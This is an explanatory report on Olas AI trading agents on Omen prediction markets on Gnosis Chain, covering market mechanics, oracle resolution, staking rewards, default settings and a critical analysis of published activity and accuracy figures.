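# Olas trading agents on Gnosis Chain prediction markets

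## How Omen and the Olas agents work

Olas trading agents are programs that bet on future events without a person picking the bets. They buy shares on Omen, a prediction market protocol on the Gnosis Chain blockchain, and they pay other programs for the probability estimates behind those purchases. Companion agents open the markets and report the results. The trading agent, now called Omenstrat, has run since 2023, and the whole system had processed more than 13 million transactions by January 2026, according to Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026).

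In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. For the question "Will it rain in Vienna on Friday?", a Yes share pays 1 dollar if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, and a No share does the reverse. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 70% expects to gain by buying Yes at any price below 70 cents. Such buying pushes the price up, which is why outsiders can read the price as a probability. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, contrast this with a bookmaker, who takes a fixed stake, varies the payout and makes a separate contract with each customer. Prediction market shares have a fixed payout and a varying price, and all Yes shares are identical, so a holder can sell before the event. The market also always holds enough money to pay every winner, whereas a bookmaker only promises to pay.

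### The chain, the wallet, the protocol and the network

Gnosis Chain is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. It runs the same kind of programs as Ethereum, an older and larger blockchain. These programs, called smart contracts, hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Users bet and pay transaction fees in xDAI, a currency pegged to the dollar. The fees are tiny. Gnosis' *The Rise of AI Agents in Prediction Markets* (2025) gives a rate of $0.0001 per 100,000 units of gas, the measure of a transaction's computing work. Agents that make small bets all day would lose their stakes to fees on a chain that charged much more.

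Each Olas agent acts through a Safe, a smart contract wallet that originated at Gnosis. The Safe holds the betting money, while the agent signs instructions with its own key and pays the fees from that key's account.

Gnosis began in 2015 as a prediction market platform. Its developers built Omen. DXdao, an online collective that has since closed, later managed it. GnosisDAO, through which holders of Gnosis's token vote, now owns Omen. Presagio is a newer website for the same markets. *GIP-113*, a request for a GnosisDAO grant by Venky, Leonardo and Diogo (2024), describes it as a new front end on Omen's original contracts. Gnosis's AI developers switched to Presagio when the old Omen site went down.

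Olas, formerly Autonolas, is a network for running autonomous agents, with its own software and a token called OLAS. The company Valory co-founded it. The prediction system grew out of a meeting between David Minarsch of Olas and Martin Köppelmann of Gnosis at Zuzalu, a 2023 gathering. According to another Olas co-founder in *The Prediction Agent Economy*, the two reasoned that the cost of human participation had held prediction markets back, and that agents could do the work instead. The agents have four roles: market creators open markets, traders bet, Mechs sell probability estimates, and closers report outcomes. Olas now also calls Mechs "Prediction Brokers."

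### Opening a market

Valory's manual *Market creator* describes how the agent of that name turns news into prediction markets. The agent collects recent headlines and summaries and passes them to a large language model (GPT-4 by default), which generates candidate questions on topics such as business, politics and weather. The agent sends these to an approval server, where people accept or reject them, and then picks one of the accepted questions at random. Olas advertises the system as "eliminating human participation", but in this design people still decide which questions can become markets.

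Opening the market takes several transactions, which are signed instructions that change the ledger. *Markets Module* describes the sequence in its documentation of prediction-market-agent-tooling, a code library that Gnosis wrote for agents on Omen. The creator posts the question to Reality.eth, a service that brings real-world answers onto a blockchain, and sets when people may start answering. The creator then registers the possible outcomes with Gnosis's Conditional Tokens contract, permits Omen's factory contract to draw the opening funds, and calls the factory to create and fund the market.

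Each xDAI a creator puts into the pool becomes one Yes share and one No share, because exactly one of the two will pay 1 xDAI at the end. A creator who puts in 10 xDAI therefore starts a pool of 10 Yes and 10 No shares. Valory's default funding is one cent, which operators can raise. Its default fee is 2%, which goes to whoever funded the pool.

### Buying a forecast, then buying shares

The packaged trader, Omenstrat, scans Omen for new markets. Its default settings, listed in *omenstrat-quickstart*, restrict it to English-language questions from one market creator's address. For each market that qualifies, the trader pays a Mech to estimate the probabilities of Yes and No. Mechs offer several tools for this. The trader usually picks the tool with the best record, but one time in ten it picks at random to keep gathering data on the others.

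The Mech then runs its AI tools on current news and data, as Olas' *Omenstrat* describes, and returns an estimate. Each Mech has its own contract on the blockchain, and the text of requests and answers is stored on IPFS, a file-sharing network, according to the agent directory RNWY. Olas retired its original Mechs in early 2026, and traders now hire Mechs through an exchange called the Mech Marketplace.

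The trader compares its estimate with the market price and buys if the expected profit exceeds a threshold. Its operator may also earn staking rewards, which are OLAS tokens paid for locking up OLAS and keeping the agent active.

No human seller has to stand on the other side of the trade. The trader buys from the pool, which is an automated market maker: a stock of shares with a pricing formula. With Y Yes shares and N No shares in the pool,

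price of Yes = N / (Y + N)

and the price of No is Y / (Y + N). Whichever share is scarcer in the pool costs more. Every purchase must also leave the product Y × N where it was, fees aside. When a trader spends s xDAI on Yes, the contract converts the money into s Yes and s No shares, adds them all to the pool, and then hands over Yes shares until the product is back at its old value. The trader receives

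Y + s − (Y × N) / (N + s)

Suppose the pool holds 10 Yes and 10 No shares, so that Yes costs 0.50 xDAI, and a trader spends 1 xDAI on Yes with no fee. The pool briefly holds 11 of each. To bring the product back to 100, it must keep 100/11, or about 9.09, Yes shares. The trader gets the other 1.91, at an average price of about 0.52 xDAI. The new price of Yes is 11 / (9.09 + 11), or about 54.8%. If the answer is Yes, the shares pay 1.91 xDAI, a profit of 0.91. With Omen's usual 2% fee, the same 1 xDAI buys about 1.87 shares.

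A bet moves the price less in a larger pool. The same 1 xDAI would lift the price from 50% to about 50.5% in a pool of 100 and 100, but to 80% in a pool of 1 and 1. A price on Omen therefore depends on how much the creator put into the pool as well as on the traders' opinions.

The creator withdraws its funds once the closing date is a day or less away. If nobody else has funded the pool, trading stops then, and the last price is up to a day old when the market formally closes. In the example, the creator withdraws 9.09 Yes and 11 No shares. It can merge 9.09 pairs back into 9.09 xDAI at once, but the remaining 1.91 No shares pay out only after the outcome is known, yielding 1.91 xDAI if the answer is No and nothing if it is Yes. The creator therefore ends up with either 11 or 9.09 xDAI from its original 10, so its gain or loss is the opposite of the trader's. In effect, creators subsidise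 the traders who forecast well, and *The Prediction Agent Economy* says that creators "don't really have a profit motive" so far.

### How an outcome becomes final

Reality.eth opens the question for answers at the closing time. Anyone can answer, including people with money in the market, but each answer needs a bond, a deposit that the answerer loses if the answer proves wrong. Under the rules in Reality.eth's *White paper*, anyone replacing the current answer must post at least double the last bond, and each new answer restarts a countdown. When the countdown runs out, the current answer becomes final. The bonds behind wrong answers go to those who gave the right one, which makes correcting a false answer profitable. The countdown lasts one day by default in Valory's market creator and three days in Gnosis's library.

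Olas closers submit the answers. In Valory's *Market Resolver* (2026), the current version of this agent, the program queries a Mech for the outcome and posts the reply with a bond of 0.01 xDAI. It also checks answers from addresses outside a trusted list and challenges those that differ from the Mech's. By default it never posts a bond above 0.04 xDAI. If a stranger disputes the closer's first answer with 0.02 xDAI, the closer can respond with 0.04. If the stranger then posts 0.08, the closer stops, since its next bond would have to be 0.16. After that, a wrong answer is corrected only if a person or another program notices it and posts the required bond.

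Relying on someone to notice false answers is a known weakness. Reality.eth warns that an attacker could flood the system with correctly answered questions to make the false ones harder for honest users to find. Closers rely on the same kind of paid AI service as traders, so the same mistake about an event can affect both the bets and the proposed result.

Until an answer is final, anyone can pay for arbitration. Omen markets use Kleros, an online court whose jurors lock up a token called PNK and can lose part of it for voting against the final ruling. The court runs on Ethereum. According to Kleros' *Cross-Chain Realitio Proxy* (2020), the person who wants a ruling pays the fee there, and a bridge carries the request to Gnosis Chain. If someone has posted a new bond in the meantime, the request fails and the payer gets the money back. Otherwise, Reality.eth freezes the question, the jurors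 vote, and the bridge carries their ruling back.

Disputes from Omen and Presagio used to go to the General Court, the highest in the Kleros hierarchy. In January 2025, PNK holders voted 89.4% in favor of 0xAlex's *KIP-72 Court Proposal on Ethereum*, which created an Oracle Court for such cases. Each market's arbitrator is set when the market opens, and Kleros fixes the court and the number of jurors in that arbitrator's contract, so the vote did not by itself move existing markets. Gnosis's library defaults to a panel of 31 jurors with a right of appeal. At the Oracle Court's proposed fee of 0.02 ETH (Ethereum's currency) per juror, a panel that size would cost 0.62 ETH, many thousands of times the closer's opening bond. The proposed periods for evidence, voting and appeal add up to about two weeks. Few people would pay 0.62 ETH to dispute the result of a market with a few xDAI in it, so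 bonds determine the result of most Omen markets.

The Oracle Court's rules direct jurors to refuse to rule on a question if, for example, none of the listed answers is right or equally reasonable readings lead to different results. Omen then splits the money equally among the options, as a participant in the *GIP-113* discussion pointed out, so each Yes or No share pays half an xDAI. A trader who bought Yes at 80 cents loses 30 cents per share, regardless of how good the forecast was.

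Once an answer is final on Reality.eth, someone must call Omen's oracle contract to pass the result to the market. Each winner must then send a transaction to redeem shares for xDAI. Omenstrat collects its winnings automatically.

### What reaches the blockchain

| Role | Work off the chain | Transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Market creator | Collects news, drafts questions, waits for approval | Opens and funds the market, withdraws the funds |
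| Trader | Compares the estimate with the price | Pays the Mech, buys shares, redeems winnings |
| Mech | Researches the question and runs a model | Delivers the estimate |
| Closer | Compares the Mech's finding with any posted answer | Pays the Mech, posts answers with bonds, reclaims bonds |

Operators also register each agent with Olas on the blockchain, which adds a few more transactions. A single bet therefore comes with several transactions that are not bets. This is consistent with Olas's count in January 2026, in which 10 million of the 13 million transactions were between agents.

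### Other bots, other markets

Olas agents share Omen with bots from Gnosis. Gnosis publishes a library of trading agents that work on the forecasting sites Presagio, Manifold, Polymarket and Metaculus. The agents listed in Gnosis' *prediction market agent* range from one that bets by coin flip to one that researches a question at length, and another copies markets from other platforms to Omen. Gnosis tracks their activity on its own public dashboard. An automated trade on Omen therefore may not come from an Olas agent, and figures for "AI agents on Omen" may include both Olas and Gnosis agents.

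Olas has also moved beyond Gnosis Chain with Polystrat, a 2026 agent that trades on Polymarket, a much larger market. Olas (2026) reports that Polystrat had made nearly 14,700 trades in 1,750 markets by early April.

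## Documents and code: what Gnosis, Olas and the operators stand to gain

### How the project began

When Minarsch and Köppelmann met at Zuzalu in 2023, they argued for trading agents because of the cost of human labour. People will research a presidential election because they follow it anyway and the sums are large, but few will research whether a company will announce a product by Friday. In the pool of 10 Yes and 10 No shares described above, someone who was certain of Yes and spent 10 xDAI would gain only 5 xDAI, which is little money for an hour's reading. A program can check the news for far less, and for hundreds of questions.

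Minarsch came to the idea with a doctorate in applied game theory and economics and experience leading work on multi-agent systems at the AI company Fetch.ai, according to an Olas grant application. Autonolas already had agents that worked through Safe wallets. In *Making Safes Autonomous*, its introduction to the Safe community, Autonolas offered to turn a wallet into a treasury manager, a yield optimiser or a source of data for other contracts. The uses it listed did not include prediction markets. In June 2023, Olas (2023) announced that its protocol was live on Gnosis Chain.

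In a forum post explaining why it backed Autonolas early, Gnosis names three results of the partnership. Safe gave agents a wallet with flexible permissions, and Gnosis Chain gave them fees low enough for very small tasks. The third was a joint decision to separate traders from Mechs, so that agents would buy services as well as perform them. As a result, traders pay Mechs for forecasts that a single program could have made internally.

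Gnosis and Olas wanted different things from the agents. Olas (2024) says Gnosis "faced declining user participation" in its prediction markets. Olas was Gnosis's supplier and wrote the piece to advertise its product, but the claim fits Gnosis's history, since the company began as a prediction market platform and had since moved into wallets and payments. A testimonial on the Olas website also credits the agents with "bringing Gnosis back into the prediction market game". Olas needed a working example. *The Prediction Agent Economy*, written partly because people kept asking what Olas was for, calls the system "a great Olas showcase".

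Gnosis also had plans for agents outside Omen. It wanted organisations to "hire" agents for predictions, and a trading agent to steady the dollar–euro price that its payments product, Gnosis Pay, depends on. It planned to try agents as writers on Farcaster, a social network. It also proposed a separate network for agents on top of Gnosis Chain, in case fees on the main chain rose. Gnosis evidently thought that the whole project depended on cheap transactions and that they might not stay cheap.

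### GnosisDAO's OLAS tokens

GnosisDAO received 8.5 million OLAS in the first half of 2024 from an investment under GIP-38, one of its governance proposals. The firm karpatkey manages the DAO's treasury, and the plan in karpatkey's *Gnosis Factor Disbursements* was to

- lock 6 million OLAS for another six months, as a sign of commitment to the project,
- put 1.5 million into a trading pool over six months, selling half of it for Gnosis's own token, GNO, to make up the other side of the pool, and
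- keep 1 million available, some of it perhaps to buy more GNO.

karpatkey's *2024 H1 in Review for Gnosis* valued the 8.5 million OLAS at $11 million, or about $1.29 per token, at June 30, 2024 prices. By then karpatkey had set up the pool and exchanged some OLAS for GNO, so the holding had begun to shrink. The new lock was due to end around the end of 2024, after which GnosisDAO could sell the tokens or lock them again. The mid-2024 figure is therefore a poor guide to what GnosisDAO owns in late 2026.

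Even at its 2024 value, GnosisDAO's OLAS was only about 1.3% of the DAO's $838 million treasury. In the same six months, GnosisDAO received 150 million SAFE, the token of the Safe wallet project, worth $202 million, or about 18 times as much as the OLAS. The agents on Omen work through Safe wallets, so each of their transactions also counts as use of Safe and Gnosis Chain. Higher transaction counts don't necessarily raise the price of any token, but they support what Gnosis tells investors and developers about its products.

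Gnosis has a stake in the agents as an investor, infrastructure provider and customer. Olas presents Gnosis as a client that deployed its system, while karpatkey describes OLAS as "a strong user of Gnosis", which makes Olas the client. Both descriptions are fair, and because each company is a client of the other, praise from Gnosis or Olas is weak evidence of how well the agents forecast.

### How the staking reward works

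Olas calls the scheme behind its staking rewards Proof of Active Agent. Moscatiello, Minarsch and colleagues, in *Olas Staking & Proof of Active Agent*, set out how it applies to a trader:

1. The operator registers the agent on the blockchain and receives a unique token that represents it. The operator also deposits OLAS in two parts: a bond, which the protocol can confiscate, and a security deposit, which it cannot.
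2. The operator hands the unique token to a staking contract, which has a limited number of places.
3. The agent goes to work. Each request it sends to a Mech adds one to a count on the blockchain.
4. At regular intervals, an agent triggers a check, because a smart contract cannot start itself. The contract compares the current count with the count at the last check.
5. If the count has risen by the required number, the contract credits the agent with a fixed amount of OLAS for each second of the period. Otherwise it credits nothing, and an agent that stays inactive too long loses its place.

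In symbols, an agent that makes R requests in a period of T seconds earns

r × T if R ≥ k, and 0 if R < k

where r is the reward per second and k the required number of requests. Requests beyond k earn nothing more.

Whoever creates a staking contract chooses its activity check, so there is no universal daily quota. Nobody can change the check's target after deployment, according to Olas' *Get agents reliably doing work for your organization*. Stakes and rewards vary too. Alpine, an early programme run by Valory, offered 50 places to operators with at least 20 OLAS and paid up to 0.5 OLAS a week. The maximum over a year would be 26 OLAS, a 130% return on 20 OLAS. According to the Alpine instructions in *trader-quickstart*, an agent lost its place after failing two checks in a row, and operators had to stay in the programme for about three days.

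That 130% was in OLAS. An operator who began with 20 OLAS and earned the maximum would have held 46 after a year, but those 46 would have been worth less than the 20 were at the start if the token's price had fallen by more than about 57%.

The check does not measure the accuracy of an agent's predictions. One of the three goals that Moscatiello and colleagues set for the system is "Intelligent Predictions", which they propose to reach by "encouraging interaction with Large Language Models". They write that the contract distributes rewards "based on trader performance", but it measures the number of requests. Two agents that meet the quota receive the same reward, even if one wins all its bets and the other loses all of them. Valory warns in *omenstrat-quickstart* that a faulty Mech tool can leave an agent paying for replies it cannot use. Under the whitepaper's rule, those requests would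 still count toward the quota.

The designers had a practical reason for counting requests. A contract can easily read a count on its own blockchain, but would need elaborate cryptographic proofs to confirm that an agent had run a model correctly somewhere else. This reason is weaker for trading than for most work, because the bets and the final answers are both on the blockchain. A contract could pay for profitable bets instead, but it would have to wait days for results, and over a short period it would mostly reward luck. Paying for correct bets would be worse, because an agent could collect by buying near-certain outcomes at 98 cents.

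The rewards are largely newly created OLAS. People who lock OLAS receive veOLAS, which lets them vote on which staking contracts get the rewards. A contract with at least 0.5% of the votes can receive up to 60,000 OLAS per voting period. Olas states that further votes do not increase the amount, although the whitepaper had proposed dividing the rewards in proportion to votes. If GnosisDAO locked its 6 million OLAS as veOLAS, it also gained a say over rewards for agents on its own chain.

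A single staking contract for the quickstart version of the trader had generated about 123,804 of the 129,382 OLAS in total rewards on Gnosis Chain (96%), according to Flipside's *OLAS Staking*, an undated community dashboard. The terms of that contract therefore mattered far more to operators than the range of goals that staking contracts could reward.

### Start-up support or bought activity

The founders defend the rewards as temporary support. *The Prediction Agent Economy* recommends them for the period "before the agents have matured to be reliably profitable". In a new market, developers do have little reason to improve a Mech that nobody pays to use, and traders have little reason to join before good Mechs exist. If rewards bring in enough traders, Mechs gain customers, developers improve the tools, and the traders may eventually profit from their bets alone.

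Moscatiello and colleagues also say how the support should end. Earnings from agents owned by the Olas DAO, the body of OLAS holders that governs the network, would gradually replace new tokens as the source of rewards. A programme would have paid off once it returned more to the DAO than it consumed. More than two years after its start, the project was still far from meeting this standard. According to Olas' *Data verification*, which includes data from September 2025 onwards, the protocol's fee stood at 0%, so there were no fees to buy back and destroy OLAS, and holders bore the cost of new tokens without getting anything back that way.

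Olas's own advertising supports the objection that the rewards simply buy activity. Olas offers blockchains "Daily Active Users, on Demand" and suggests that they pay agents to "boost your chain, protocol or app activity". It also pays developers $10,000 when a new agent reaches 100 daily active copies and another $40,000 when it reaches 1,000. A blockchain can buy a higher user count, and a count raised this way is weak evidence that anyone wants the agents' forecasts.

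Mech sales have the same weakness as evidence of demand. Traders qualify for rewards by sending paid requests to Mechs, so part of the money meant for traders becomes Mech income. That income could rise because traders value the forecasts more, or only because more of them are collecting OLAS. Purchases by people or companies that earn no staking rewards would be better evidence.

The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen if the rewards stopped. One test is whether agents profit from the markets alone. After subtracting the cost of bets, Mech requests and transaction fees, Olas calculates a "partial" return from prediction markets and a "final" return that adds staking rewards. Operators have a reason to keep running agents without rewards if the partial return is positive, but depend on the rewards if only the final return is. Agents that run without staking provide another test,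 since *trader-quickstart* gave operators that option from early on.

### The trader's default settings

Most people who install a program leave many of its settings alone, so the defaults shape how the agents behave as a group. Valory publishes them in its quickstart repository. The main ones in the May 2026 version of *omenstrat-quickstart* were these:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
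| Bet size | Fixed | The stake does not grow with the gap between estimate and price |
| Minimum potential profit | 0.1 xDAI after costs | The agent skips bets with little to win |
| Markets | One creator's address | The agent ignores everyone else's markets |
| Choice of Mech tool | Best past accuracy, with 10% random choice | The agent keeps testing other tools |
| Staking target reached | Stop trading | The agent places no more bets for that period |
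| Low balance | Stop below 0.01 xDAI | The operator must add money |

Agents take accuracy into account when choosing a tool, using a method called epsilon-greedy that usually picks the tool with the best record and otherwise picks at random. With ten tools and 10% random choice, the tool with the best record gets about 91% of requests (90% plus a tenth of the random ones), and the other nine get 1% each. A tool with a good record can keep getting most of an agent's requests for some time after its answers get worse. Operators can exclude a tool by hand if they notice the decline.

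The minimum profit requirement rules out many safe bets. With a stake of 0.5 xDAI, a share price of 90 cents leaves at most about 0.06 xDAI to win, so the agent does not buy, even if it estimates a 99% chance of winning. This keeps agents from spending money on tiny gains, but it also leaves some prices too low even when agents have evidence that they should be higher.

By default, an agent stops betting once it reaches the staking target, which is relevant to the dispute over rewards. An operator who expected the next bet to be profitable would have no financial reason to stop just because the agent had already earned its OLAS. Stopping makes sense if the next bet is likely to lose money or if the operator wants to limit risk. Valory's choice of default suggests that it expected the typical operator to run an agent for the staking reward. Operators who trust their agents' forecasts can turn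 the setting off.

The defaults have changed. Moscatiello and colleagues described a trader that based its stake on the Mech's confidence, but in May 2026 a trader did so only if its operator chose that setting. The older *trader-quickstart* also loaded a ranking of Mech tools based on many days of earlier trading, which replaced any ranking the operator's own agent had learned. This gave new agents a better start, but they all began with the same ranking.

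### Sizing a bet by the Kelly criterion

Operators who want the stake to reflect the estimate can switch to the Kelly criterion, a rule from gambling and investment theory that sets the stake to maximize a bankroll's expected growth rate over many bets. Any other stake reduces that growth rate, and larger stakes also lead to losses that are hard to recover with later wins.

Suppose a Yes share costs q, the agent puts the chance of Yes at p, and it bets a fraction f of its money. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f(1 − q)/q, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The expected growth rate is

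p × ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

and it is highest when

f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

For example, an agent with 10 xDAI might estimate a 70% chance of Yes when Yes shares cost 60 cents. The formula gives 0.10 / 0.40, or 25% of the bankroll, which is 2.5 xDAI. The default cap in *omenstrat-quickstart* cuts this to 2 xDAI. Ignoring fees and any price movement, the agent gets 3.33 shares. It gains 1.33 xDAI if the answer is Yes and loses 2 xDAI if it is No. If 70% is the true chance, the average gain is 0.33 xDAI.

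Other settings limit when the agent bets. Its estimate must exceed the price by at least 3 percentage points. At a price of 60 cents, an estimate of 62% leads to no bet, and 63% leads to a bet of 0.75 xDAI. The estimated probability must also be at least 50%. One side of a yes-or-no question always meets that condition, so the setting makes a difference only if the agent applies it to the side it wants to buy. It would then refuse a Yes share at 30 cents when it puts the chance at 45%, although that bet has a higher expected profit per xDAI than the bet at 60 cents. Refusing such bets raises the proportion of bets an agent wins, but it can lower the agent's profit.

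On Omen the price also rises as the agent buys, which makes large bets less attractive. In a pool of 8 Yes and 12 No shares, Yes again starts at 60 cents. With the same estimate and bankroll and no fee, the best stake falls from 2.5 xDAI to about 1.4, well below the cap. The simple formula no longer applies, so the program compares possible stakes on a grid of 500 points by default.

These calculations all treat the Mech's estimate as the true probability. If the true chance in the first example is 60%, the 2 xDAI bet breaks even on average before fees. If it is 50%, the agent loses 0.33 xDAI on average, as much as it expected to gain. Kelly sizing makes such mistakes more expensive because the agent bets more the further an estimate is above the price.

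## Blockchain records: activity, accuracy and returns

Olas agents pay, bet and collect their winnings on a public blockchain, so anyone can count what they do and check how their bets turned out. Most of the published figures come from Olas and measure activity. Fewer measure forecast quality, and fewer still measure trading profit.

### The share of Safe transactions

Olas often promotes the agents by their share of Safe transactions on Gnosis Chain. The reported share has risen over time, but the figures don't all cover the same period:

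| Date | Reported share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably the earliest | Over 4% | All Safe transactions on the chain |
| 2024 | Over 10% | Safe transactions in the chain's whole life |
| September 2024 | 28.3% | Safe transactions "ever made" on the chain |
| November 2024 | Over 35% | "All" Safe transactions, no period given |
| November 2024 | "The majority" | Safe transactions, apparently recent ones |
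| Undated | Over 75% | Safe transactions on "many days" |
| April 2026 | "Most" | Safe transactions, apparently since 2023 |

The 4% comes from the Safe Ecosystem Foundation's *The new AI agent economy will run on smart accounts*. *The Prediction Agent Economy* reported the 10%, based on just over 300,000 agent transactions, and the Safe Ecosystem Foundation published the same share. The 28.3% is from Olas' *Q3 2024* (2024), and "most" is from Olas' *Q1 2026* (2026). The 75% comes from a testimonial by Martin Köppelmann of Gnosis on Olas' home page, *Co-own AI*. RNWY's *Olas Mech Marketplace* has almost the same sentence, so its figure is probably copied from Köppelmann's and not a separate measurement.

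A single Olas page gives the 35% figure for November 2024 and quotes Köppelmann on a "majority". The two are compatible if the 35% covers the chain's whole history and Köppelmann meant recent activity. A lifetime share can rise from 28.3% to 35% in two months only if the agents' share during those months was well above 35%. If the 1.3 million agent transactions that Olas reported in September made up the 28.3%, the chain would have had about 4.6 million Safe transactions by then. At the 340,000 agent transactions a month that Olas reported in November, the agents would have had to make about 64% of new Safe transactions to reach 35% in two months. This is only a rough check, because Olas described the 1.3 million as one quarter's activity and was counting agents on eight chains.

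A majority is also plausible for 2026. According to Olas' *Introducing the Agent Economy Explorer* (2026), the agents made about 521,000 transactions in the 30 days to June 14, 2026, a pace of 1.58 million a quarter. That is almost three times the 561,252 payments that Gnosis Pay, whose payment cards draw on Safes, handled in the second quarter (Gnosis, 2026). Other people and programs also use Safes, so the comparison doesn't prove that the agents made a majority.

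The agents' high share comes from a small number of very active wallets. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation's *Second Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that 578,714 Safes had been created on Gnosis Chain by April. About 375 trading agents were active on an average day in June, or roughly one for every 1,500 Safes.

Gnosis Chain is also a small part of Safe's business. Safes on all chains made nearly 130 million transactions in the second quarter, with World App accounting for 52% and Polymarket for 35.7%, according to The Block's *Safe smart accounts process nearly 130 million transactions in record quarter* (2026). At their June pace, the Olas traders on Omen would have made about 1.2% of the quarter's total.

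### The share of the whole chain

Gnosis Chain processed 25,818,351 transactions in the second quarter of 2026, by Gnosis' count. If the agents kept up their June pace all quarter, they made about 1.58 million of these, or 6%. They may have been slower earlier in the quarter. Olas put their total since 2023 at over 13 million in January, and it was 14.3 million by mid-June. If both totals cover the same agents, the agents averaged at most about 9,600 transactions a day in between, against 17,400 a day in the last 30 days. Comparing the 30-day count with the chain's 8,911,769 transactions in June doesn't require assuming a steady pace all quarter, and gives a share of 5.8%.

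Outside counts of the chain's traffic vary more. Dune's *Gnosis Chain* lists 2.38 million transactions a week, or 340,000 a day, which is close to Gnosis's June average of 297,000. DefiLlama's *Gnosis* lists 867,045 in 24 hours. The agents' June pace would be about 5% of Dune's total and 2% of DefiLlama's. Neither snapshot has a date, and the sites may define a transaction or an active address differently. DefiLlama lists 31,633 active addresses in a day, far more than the 12,360 Dune lists in a week. The 6% estimate is better because both of its counts come from the same months, but it assumes Olas and Gnosis count transactions the same way, including those that bundle several actions.

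A share of transactions is also different from a share of money. The Olas home page lists 11,465,731 transactions between agents, with total fees of $91,951.62, or less than a cent per transaction. Gnosis Pay's 561,252 card payments in one quarter totaled $26.4 million, or about $47 each.

### How many forecasters there are

Olas measures daily active agents by counting the Safe wallets that made at least one transaction for an agent that day (UTC). In the 30 days to June 14, 2026, an average of 375 trading agents were active each day, each making about 46 transactions a day. The figures from November 2024 were over 300 agents and over 340,000 transactions a month, or about 38 transactions per agent per day. The growth in transactions since then has come from both more agents and more activity per agent.

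The 46 transactions include payments to Mechs and redemptions of winnings as well as bets. If every bet took one payment, one purchase and one redemption, an agent would place about 15 bets a day. It would place fewer if it often paid for a forecast and then decided not to buy.

The 375 wallets may belong to fewer than 375 people, because Pearl, the Olas app for running agents, has let one user run as many agents as they like since early 2026. The blockchain also can't show how independently a wallet acts. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of AI investment agents, notes that on-chain data in general shows what an agent did, "but not who or what initiated the action". An Olas registration and a regular pattern of Mech payments are good signs that a program is at work, but they don't rule out a person changing its settings or stepping in.

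Even agents with different owners often buy forecasts from the same Mech. RNWY found that the busiest Mech on Gnosis Chain had completed more than 371,000 jobs for only 245 clients, an average of about 1,500 each. If that Mech misreads a news story, many of its clients will make the same mistake.

Statistics offers a way to see how much this matters. If n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of all of them is only as accurate as the average of

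n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. With 375 agents and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 10 forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 2. Nobody has published the real correlation for Olas agents, but the shared tools and default settings give reason to expect a high one. This weakens a claim in *The Prediction Agent Economy* that agreement among 90% of traders is "a strong signal" that an event will happen. It might mean only that 90% of them asked the same Mech.

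### The share of Omen's betting

Transaction counts don't measure the agents' share of Omen's business, because an agent that pays for 40 forecasts and bets once adds more transactions than a person who stakes 100 xDAI on one market.

The closest source for the agents' share of betting on Omen is Valory's *Traders monitoring dashboard*, which sorts traders into three groups. "Olas traders" use Mechs and are registered with Olas, "non-Olas traders" use Mechs but aren't registered, and "unclassified" traders don't use Mechs. The dashboard counts the active traders in each group, but its weekly totals of money bet leave out unclassified traders. Dividing the Olas total by the overall total would therefore give the agents' share of betting by traders who use Mechs, which could be far higher than their share of all betting on Omen. The Gnosis dashboard doesn't supply the missing totals, because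 it covers only Gnosis's own bots.

Traders buy from the liquidity pool and normally add nothing to it, so the Olas share of liquidity depends on how much its market creators put in compared with other market creators. Agents could place nearly all the bets on Omen even if one company funded most of the pools.

Growth in Valory's "non-Olas" group would be evidence of real demand for forecasts, because unregistered traders can't earn staking rewards.

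### Counts of paid Mech requests

Outsiders have also counted the agents' payments for forecasts:

- ASPERN's *what autonomous capital is actually doing*, a live tracker of agent activity, lists 3,379,273 paid requests on Olas and 88 suppliers in an undated snapshot. It counts deliveries separately.
- RNWY counted more than 359,000 jobs on the Mech Marketplace across all chains. That is fewer than the 371,000 it lists for a single Mech, so the two numbers probably date from different times.
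- Olas counts 11.5 million agent-to-agent transactions.

Part of the gap exists because Olas's total includes the original Mechs, which it retired in early 2026, while RNWY covers only the marketplace that replaced them. If Olas counts a request and its delivery as two transactions, its total would represent about 5.7 million requests, still well above ASPERN's figure.

The outside counts confirm that agents have paid for forecasts on a large scale, but they are less independent than they look. RNWY took its data from Olas's own public indexes, so it could catch errors in Olas's arithmetic but would repeat any errors in the underlying data. ASPERN says it reads public blockchain and trading-venue data.

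RNWY's busiest Mech earned $3,713.92 in total, about one cent per job. At that price, ASPERN's 3.4 million requests would have cost about $34,000, which leaves little to pay for developing better forecasting tools without other funding.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Olas has published these accuracy figures:

| Date | Accuracy | Agents covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Up to 81% | Not stated |
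| November 2024 | 79% | Not stated |
| December 2025 | Up to about 74% | "Selected" agents |
| June 2026 | 68% | Average for Omenstrat over 30 days |

The decline from 81% to 68% doesn't show that the agents got worse. "Up to" describes the best result, and the December figure, from Olas' *Q4 2025* (2025), covers agents that Olas selected. Only the June figure is clearly an average over a stated period. Olas has tracked accuracy daily only since late 2025, so there is no matching series for 2024. The AI models, the questions and the traders' settings have also changed. For example, a rule against buying shares with little left to win, like the current default, lowers accuracy by removing many easy bets, even if the forecasts are just as good.

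Olas publishes the database query behind its success rate. The query takes the latest 10,000 bets on markets that have an answer, leaves out invalid outcomes, and checks whether each bet was on the winning side. Each bet counts equally, so a question with 200 bets has 200 times the weight of a question with one.

This makes the figure less certain than it would be with 10,000 independent bets. If all the bets were independent, the standard error (the typical amount by which chance moves the result) would be about half a percentage point at 68% accuracy. If they covered only 100 questions and all the agents took the same side on each, it would be almost 5 points. Accuracy could then move from 68% to 75% even if the agents stayed the same. The 10,000 bets also cover a short time. The agents would place that many in less than two days if a third of their June transactions were bets, or in about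 six days if a tenth were.

The outcomes used to score predictions can be wrong, because closers, like traders, get their answers from Mechs. If a closer repeats the traders' mistake and nobody disputes it, the traders' wrong predictions are recorded as correct.

High accuracy may also reflect easy questions. If 68% of questions resolved No, which is possible when many ask whether something unusual will happen within a few days, a program that always answered No would be 68% accurate. Olas doesn't give the share of No answers alongside its accuracy figures, but its query retrieves each market's final answer, so anyone who runs it could calculate that share and compare it with the agents' accuracy.

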